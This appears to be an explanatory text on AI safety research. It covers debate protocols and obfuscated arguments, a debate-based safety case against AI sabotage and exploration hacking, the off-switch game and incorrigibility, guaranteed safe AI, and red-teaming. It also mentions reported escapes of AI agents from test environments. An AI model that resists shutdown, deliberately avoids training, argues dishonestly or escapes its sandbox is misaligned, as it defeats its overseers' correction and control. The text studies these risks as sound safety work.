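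Whenever a dishonest strategy worked, the team changed the rules to prevent it and tried again. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team therefore made the debaters list their claims and argue about one at a time.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, which do not displace more. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't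 know which claim is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. In theory, this rule extends debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

The team found no rule that stopped one other strategy, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater offers a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know it contains a mistake, but neither knows where.

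They give a recipe for building one. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. He then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together the claims imply F, so one of them must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The dishonest debater can split each claim again the same way, using new statements. Each round doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds, one of 1,024 claims is false.

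In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking a random step finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. A judge would have to check 900 steps for a 90% chance of finding it, and a judge with enough time to do that would have little need for a debate. The argument also looks almost the same as a correct one, since the other 999 steps pass inspection.

An honest debater can be sure that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A fast test can prove that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which, in this round and every later one, could factor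 the number.

Barnes ran into a similar problem in a physics debate in which she played both sides. She was sure that, without friction, water must squirt equally far from two pipes, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

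Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They give no success rate and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the experiments don't measure how often the strategy would win. But a single working example refutes the assumption that an honest debater can always find the flaw.

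One reader suggested that the honest debater could tell the judge that the argument is of this suspicious kind. That might work for RSA-2048, where the dishonest argument looks strange. But in a physics debate, the honest debater's only reason for saying so might be a feeling, after solving many similar problems, that the approach is messy. A judge can't check that feeling, and honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step.

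The theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim. The problem is a model gap, since the debaters in the environment model have abilities that real systems lack. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. If an argument's conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps were wrong, checking ten steps at random would expose a false conclusion about 65% of the time.

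### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changes the model so that the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with no such limit. One debater writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The other looks for a faulty step, and the human judge examines only a small, fixed number of steps. If one step out of 1,000 is flawed, an honest opponent can check them all and point the judge to the flawed one. For a legal contract, a human rater would read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

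They also proved one of their main theorems in Lean. The Lean proof covers human judges who may answer the same question differently on different occasions. It makes a mathematical mistake in that theorem unlikely, but it isn't evidence that a complete argument of the required kind will be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it may be too long. An AI system might reach an answer in steps that only an AI system can judge, while a version that people could judge would be too long for the system to produce. Breaking the short version into smaller and smaller pieces during the debate would avoid this problem but bring back obfuscated arguments.

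### Putting probabilities on the claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process with that subclaim. At the end, a human judges one small claim. The prover gains from an error in the estimates only if it gets the direction right, and it gains more from larger errors.

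Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can answer that the whole claim is false but that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the error falls to about 0.01, and after a third round to about 0.001. Three rounds produce 1,000 possible final claims, and the estimator has kept its errors small without knowing which one contains the flaw.

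However, an estimator could also respond to a correct argument in this way, by estimating that one of ten true subclaims is false. The honest prover could then expose only a small error. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of changing from its true value, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

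For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies found this. Reversing two of the eight results removes the majority. If somebody picks the two at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of changing, but the conclusion changes every time, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 12 steps that must all be right, one random mistake is enough to change the conclusion. Each step has only a 1 in 12 chance of changing, so ρ is 12.

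These numbers affect how much computation the estimator needs. If the prover splits claims for d rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/20,736 when ρ is 12. A dishonest prover's gains from the estimator's errors must stay below that amount, or the rewards won't separate honest provers from dishonest ones. The theorem's upper limit on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the precision, so it is 6,561 times higher when ρ is 12 than when ρ is 4. Each extra subclaim per round also multiplies this limit by about eight. The computation actually needed may be much lower, but the proof guarantees a practical amount only for arguments that are fairly stable and split into few subclaims.

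The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable, which makes debate less useful but doesn't reward false answers. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others) instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. The paper's last three authors found and fixed the mistake. This was a mathematical error, and a proof checker would have rejected a proof of the false theorem. Before attacking the assumptions of a theorem like this one, a tester should ask whether anyone has checked its proof by machine.

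| Version of debate | What the honest side must be able to do | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2018 | Find the flaw in any false argument | The search takes too much computation |
| Doubly-efficient, 2023 | Write out or check a complete argument | The argument is too long to write out |
| Prover-estimator, 2025 | As prover, give a stable argument and answer every subclaim; as estimator, give probabilities that the prover can't fault | Every workable argument is unstable |

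### From the theorem to a trained system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
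2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems support only the claim that good play leads to few mistakes, and even that depends on people judging the final points well. The separate claim that training produces good play could fail if the system deliberately avoids certain good moves so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. One test they suggest is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

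The claim about harm depends on where the system runs. In the sketch, one copy works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. A tester would want to check that the data centre is really offline, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

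Experiments with trained models have tested parts of the theory. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models learned mathematics from an AI judge's scores. When the researchers trained a single model this way, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than consultancy, where a single AI system argues its case to the judge, but only if the judge was capable enough. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game and report misaligned incentives, despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory. The mathematics and prover-estimator experiments used tasks with answers that the researchers could check, so they are weaker evidence about how debate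 would work on its intended questions, whose answers nobody can check.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with a model of one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action that could help or harm the human, and it has three options:

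- Act without asking, disabling the off switch if necessary.
- Switch itself off.
- Defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is then worth

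0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly at rate r, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

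0.6 × (1 − r) × 10 − 0.4 × r × 10 = 6 − 10r

Above r = 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot acts without asking. More generally, if p is the probability that the action is good, deferring beats acting when r is less than 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good therefore won't defer to a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original model's assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

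### What happens when the robot's beliefs are wrong

The robot doesn't know the true values of p and r, so it has to use estimates. Suppose the action really has a 60% chance of being good and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot has the right figure for the human but may be wrong about the action:

| Robot's estimate of p | Acting seems worth | Deferring seems worth | Robot's choice | Actual expected value |
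|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defers | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defers | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts | 2 |

The overconfident robot follows the same rule as the others, and by its own estimates it makes the right choice.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) develops an objection of this kind. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a broader model in which a robot learns what a human wants while helping. The robot has a reason to obey a shutdown command as long as it can learn something from the command about which actions are valuable. Carey constructs scenarios in which errors in the robot's model of possible rewards remove that reason. For instance, a programmer might leave out of the model the kind of harm that the human is trying to prevent. The robot might then be certain that its action is good and treat the command as a human mistake.

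Carey dropped the premise that the robot's model is correct and showed that the conclusion no longer followed. He did this without running an experiment with people or claiming that the original mathematics was wrong. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in building the robot, which is also when this premise is most likely to be false.

### Whether more uncertainty would help

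*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises Carey's result as showing that a system may still be incorrigible if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified. On this summary, the obvious remedy is to specify the uncertainty better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their game as a simplification and argue that designers should build systems that are uncertain about their own utility functions. The table gives this reply some support, because the robot that was 90% sure was badly wrong about the action but still had enough doubt to defer.

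*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) strengthens part of this case. It models a human with limited rationality who communicates preferences to an AI system, and shows that the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values. This result is compatible with Carey's objection that uncertainty may not be enough, because it shows only that uncertainty is necessary.

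A robot can't always correct a wrong belief by watching people, either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on how sure a robot can become of a human's goal when the human's best action also suits another goal. For example, people fill a kettle for both tea and coffee, so a robot that was 99% sure someone wanted tea when they wanted coffee would still be 99% sure after watching them fill it.

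*The Oversight Game* (2025) proposes a different reason for an AI system to defer to people, in a model that includes the off-switch game as a special case. The system learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about what people want. The argument instead assumes that the rewards are right, since a system trained on the wrong ones could learn not to ask.

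Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown commands under a weaker assumption, such as that programmers have correctly implemented one small, verified module, but he describes difficulties with simple ways of achieving this. Such a module would be much easier to test because testers could list its assumptions and attack them one at a time, which is impossible for everything that a robot might wrongly believe.

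The disadvantage is that the robot would also obey mistaken commands. In the original example, if the human errs 45% of the time, deferring is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2, so obeying loses 0.5 per decision. A designer who trusts the robot's estimates will see this as waste, but one who doesn't will probably consider it a small loss in exchange for a switch that still works when the estimates are wrong.

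## Testing a model of the outside world

In the off-switch game, the weak point was the robot's beliefs about people. To prove that an AI system will not harm anyone, developers also need an environment model of the people, machines and places that its actions could affect, and that model can be wrong too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models and proving safety relative to them. Critics doubt that anybody can make the models good enough.

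### A world model, a specification and a verifier

"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of designs with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. It is an environment model on a much larger scale.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

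In many of these designs, the AI system only proposes actions, and none is carried out until the verifier approves it. The system itself can therefore remain a black box. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as "according to the world model, the chance of harm is at most 1%".

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
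|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 4: fuzzing from outside the system | 10: a proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

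They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. However, the levels describe what a method would achieve if it succeeded, so a high level isn't evidence that it did. One system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A claim that depends on both is only as reliable as the weaker model.

### Modelling people without predicting them

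A safety proof for a warehouse robot may not need an exact prediction of where workers will walk. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop. Its specification is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. The only assumption in the world model is that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot stops, it travels at most 0.5 metres and a person travels at most 1 metre. If it brakes whenever anyone comes within 1.5 metres, it meets the specification however the workers move within that speed limit.

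*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the original proposal, calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen, along with much that can't. Every claim in the model has to be true, but the model doesn't have to be exact.

The model's limit on how fast people move has to hold in the real warehouse. A worker on a scooter at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in half a second, so the robot would have to brake at 3 metres. The developers could raise the limit to 10 metres per second, but then the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 5.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly ever move.

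Where there is no firm limit, developers can estimate how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The limit ε has to hold at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is then at least 37% if ε is 0.001, 90% if it is 0.0001 and 99.9% if it is 0.000001. The value of ε also needs evidence. If a tester observes N independent steps without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/N. Supporting an ε of one in a million would therefore take about 3 million independent steps without an error.

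One suggestion in the reply is to verify the system for one short period at a time. With ε at 0.001, ten steps are safe with probability 99%. But 100 periods of ten steps make 1,000 steps, and the probability falls back to 37% unless something detects the model's errors. The proposal therefore includes a run-time monitor, which compares events with the model's predictions, and a simple backup controller that takes over when they disagree. In one version, the proof only has to show that the main controller stays in states from which the backup can recover. This suits a robot that can stop, but it is much less useful for an irreversible action, such as sending a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer.

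### Whether only a proof can stop a very capable adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a stronger claim, that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Their argument has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
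2. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Other kinds of evidence can't be trusted, because such an adversary could fake the evidence or manipulate the people who judge it.

They argue that proofs are different because even the most intelligent system can't prove something false, and because proofs are easy to check. One checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.

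The second step works only if the axioms describe the computer completely. Otherwise, a missing proof means that the axioms allow an accident, which may still be impossible in practice. For example, if the axioms allow people to run at 10 metres per second, nobody can prove that braking at 1.5 metres is safe, but there may be no way to cause an accident in a warehouse where everyone walks.

"Provably impossible" means impossible if the axioms are true, and an adversary will look for places where they are wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Testing can miss such weaknesses too. Kang and Kim report that the environment from which AI agents escaped in July 2026 had passed OpenAI's own checks despite having weaknesses that nobody knew about.

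Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving properties of the hardware as well. They want devices with sensors for heat, electric fields, pressure and other signs of tampering, which would erase their secret keys when they detected an attack. Ideally, a proof would show that the device detects every physically possible attack. But somebody would still have to define "physically possible" in the model, and that definition would become the natural place to attack.

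*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more general objection from Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible because a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest restricting the system to conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. This is a reasonable answer for everyday physics. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells.

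### Has the problem only moved?

According to the reply, the two most substantial critiques came from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argues that proofs will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

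Dickson adds that to predict physical events, a verifier would need detailed data about the starting conditions as well as the rules. Scientists' knowledge of both is far from complete for human bodies and societies. He expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. If only a superintelligent system could build the models, they would arrive too late to protect anyone from that system.

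Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one method among several. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each failure would or wouldn't happen.

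He also points out that neural networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proofs about the network itself, but a weaker one to designs where the verifier checks only the proposed action. The proof for the warehouse robot is about when it brakes, so a neural network could choose its route without being verified itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them. They are right, and this helps testers, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are any more accurate.

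They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which means that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a model accurate enough for one harmful plan to work may not be accurate enough for a safety guarantee, which has to cover every plan.

It makes sense to do threat modelling before formal modelling. Listing threats takes less work, and it can reveal something that a formal model would have left out. But a list can't cover all the ways in which known parts interact, so the formal model is useful for checking those combinations. A power network with 50 switches has 2⁵⁰ settings, or about a million billion, and a verifier may be able to rule out a dangerous setting without anyone listing them all.

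### From a software component to harm to people

How serious these objections are depends on the claim. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds called this a request for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a much narrower guarantee, that a machine cannot make certain pathogens. The reply describes something in between. The table compares these claims with a purely digital one, that an AI system has translated a program correctly:

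| Claim | What the model has to describe | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A program translated from C to Rust gives the same results | The permitted inputs | One permitted input that gives two different results |
| A DNA machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list | The machine, its software and the list | One listed sequence that it makes |
| No protein in a DNA sequence could let a virus enter a human cell | The proteins on human cells and how others interact with them | A known human virus that passes the check |
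| Nothing the machine makes will ever harm anyone | Human bodies and everything people might do with the product | Harm by any route |

Dickson's arguments about biology don't affect the claim about translated code and barely affect the claim about a fixed list, although a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list. His more relevant objection to the list claim is that a buyer can't tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The reply proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that the buyer would also have to trust the hardware.

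According to the reply, Dickson thought that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body. The reply argues that a guarantee doesn't need to predict symptoms, such as how often a patient will cough, and could instead check whether the virus can enter human cells. This would mean comparing each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair of proteins would let the virus in, it couldn't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because an overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases. The reply acknowledges that the broader system it builds on this check is beyond current capabilities.

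This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would do, but it also changes the specification. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, DNA screening is supposed to reject sequences that could help to produce toxic chemicals as well as pathogens. Toxic chemicals can cause harm without infecting anyone, so even a perfect proof about cell entry would leave part of that specification unproved.

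The reply defends guarantees against only some kinds of harm. According to the reply, the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for most problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson's critique is much less damaging to this narrower version, but others had made the broader claims he attacked. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted designs to be "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people.

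### Looking for events that the model rules out

A tester can start attacking a world model before anyone has built the AI system. One easy method is to collect real events and check whether the model allows them. For the warehouse robot, the tester could use accident reports, near misses and security videos from any similar warehouse. A person who falls 3 metres from a ladder is moving at nearly 8 metres per second at the bottom, so one report of such a fall refutes the model's limit of 2 metres per second. The tester then works out whether the robot would still have stopped in time. If not, the developers have a counterexample to the safety claim as well as an error in the model.

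A second method is to compare the model's predictions with data that its developers didn't use to build it. Suppose the model says that a machine has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during a run. In 1,000 independent runs, that should happen at most ten times on average. If it happens 30 times, the model is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of seeing 30 or more would be less than one in a million if the model were right.

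The choice of data matters as much as the amount. If the tester holds back random days from the warehouse that supplied the rest of the data, the model may pass because it has learned patterns specific to that warehouse. Holding back a whole site or the most recent months is a harder test. People may also change their behaviour because of the system, and data from before it was introduced can't reveal that change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

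A model can also be accurate enough for a system to perform well without supporting a guarantee. The reply describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. Losing an occasional point to a badly modelled bounce hardly matters, but the same error rate could be unacceptable in a robot that works near people.

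Data can't reveal a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet, so a tester should also ask experts how the system's actions could lead to harm. The experts should write down these causal paths before they see the model, because otherwise they may only check the paths already in it. The tester then looks for each path in the model. For example, if an AI system that manages a power grid offers cheap electricity at midnight, thousands of cars could start charging at once and overload a local cable. A model that treats demand as independent of price excludes this path.

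A world model produced by machine learning may include many possible theories and give each a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether it gives enough weight to published scientific models. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a certain mechanism exists and that, if so, it would cause harm 10% of the time. The mechanism then adds 0.5% to the total risk. If the learned model gives the mechanism a probability of only 0.01%, it adds just 0.001%, and the verifier could approve a system that should have failed a 0.1% risk limit. This test works only for mechanisms that somebody has already proposed.

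The AI system can also find errors in the world model without searching for them. Suppose these errors cause the verifier to approve one in 10,000 harmful plans. If the system submits 10,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. A system that deliberately looks for weaknesses would need fewer attempts. The tester should therefore let an adversary submit plans repeatedly and count how many attempts it needs to get a harmful plan approved.

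As a defence, the reply suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then give that solution or decline to answer, but it would have no choice of plans to exploit. Few practical tasks have only one correct solution, so the reply also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much choice the system has.

### What ARIA changed by 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

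Shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

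It also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The revised plan of May 2026 gives another reason for the change of direction. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

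Dalrymple himself doubts that reliable AI will arrive soon enough. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* reported on an interview in which he warned against assuming that advanced systems are reliable. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him saying that the science is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thought there might still be time to control the systems and limit the damage.

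These changes move the programme towards narrower claims about software, where the critics' objections are weakest. But ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not the failure of a world model, so the changes are only weak evidence that Dickson was right about physical systems.

The new plan does account for the risk of bad assumptions. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over proof work, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is seeking tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare a running system with its model.

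ARIA's earlier projects on physical systems are also continuing. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. A tester could hold back the records of a real drug shortage and check whether the models include it as a possible outcome. The tester could also ask hospital pharmacists, who see what happens after a delivery fails, for sequences of events missing from the models. For instance, a hospital that runs out of one drug may switch to another, and if enough hospitals do the same, the second drug runs out too.

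## Running the red team and reading its results

Before a red team attacks a proved system, someone has to decide who will be on it, what they may see and do, how long they have, and what counts as success. If the attack fails, these decisions determine how much anyone can conclude from the failure. The system may be safe, or the attackers may have run out of time or never tested a false assumption.

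### Choosing the attackers and their rules

| Decision | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The developers, who know the system and can start at once | Outsiders, who don't share the developers' beliefs or want the proof to survive |
| Do they see the proof? | Yes, because its assumptions are a list of targets | No, because they may then look in places the list leaves out |
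| May they break the model's rules? | No, so that any success points to a fault in the proof or its tools | Yes, because real attackers will, and nothing else can reveal a model gap |
| What access do they get? | Source code and a foothold inside the system, which saves time | Only what a stranger has, which shows how hard a real attack would be |
| How long do they have? | A fixed period, so that the cost is known and rounds are comparable | Until they run out of ideas, which suits rare or subtle faults |
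| What counts as success? | A violation of the safety claim, which is what users care about | Any false assumption, which is easier to find and gives an early warning |

Organisers with enough money can often use two groups, giving one the list of assumptions and the other only the code, with no sign that anyone has proved anything about it. Gopinathan took the second approach with lean-zip.

The organisers should decide which attacks to forbid based on where people will use the system. Forbidding physical attacks is reasonable for a server in a guarded building, but in a phone test it would have excluded the IP Box. Whatever they forbid stays on the list of assumptions as untested.

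The red team and the system's owner should agree in writing on what counts as a successful attack before the first attempt. For the PIN device, an attack could count as successful if it gets the device to check a fourth wrong PIN in a row. Without a written criterion, the owner of a broken system can later say that the attack was out of scope, and an attacker who found little can present a harmless crash as a break-in. Part of the libcrux dispute was about whether an error in a specification is a bug in "verified code", and an agreed criterion would have settled that in advance.

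If the attackers are AI systems, the organisers also have to confine them to the test environment. Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had unintended internet access. It searched about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, one from January 2026. A written rule against attacking outside systems is not enough, so somebody should check from inside the environment that the internet is unreachable.

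### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

The best-known red-team exercises on proved software were part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly by itself or carry up to two pilots. The attackers were professional penetration testers who, according to Aviation Today (2016), came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS.

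*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an attacker model in which the attackers had no physical access to the vehicles but knew everything about them, including the design documents and all the source code. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. It assumed that the hardware was correct.

| Round | What the attackers had | Result |
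|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Six weeks, documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Phase 1 | The same, for wireless attacks on the quadcopter | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | The same, for both aircraft, plus administrator rights in one part of the onboard computer | They destroyed the camera software but couldn't affect the flight |
| Phase 3 | An infected USB device and malicious camera software on the helicopter | The rebuilt helicopter resisted both |

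In the first round, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the helicopter lasted less than an hour because of configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. AFCEA says the attackers spent one month on each vehicle in that round, rather than six weeks, and quotes Fisher calling this "not a particularly significant level of effort".

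By the end of Phase 1, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code. The researchers had proved that the code was memory-safe, dropped any malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message it received.

Changes other than the proofs explain at least part of the difference between the first two rounds. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so ordinary encryption would have stopped one of the easiest attacks. The researchers also rewrote the flight software in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors by design. An unproved quadcopter with encryption and Ivory software might also have survived Phase 1, but nobody tested one.

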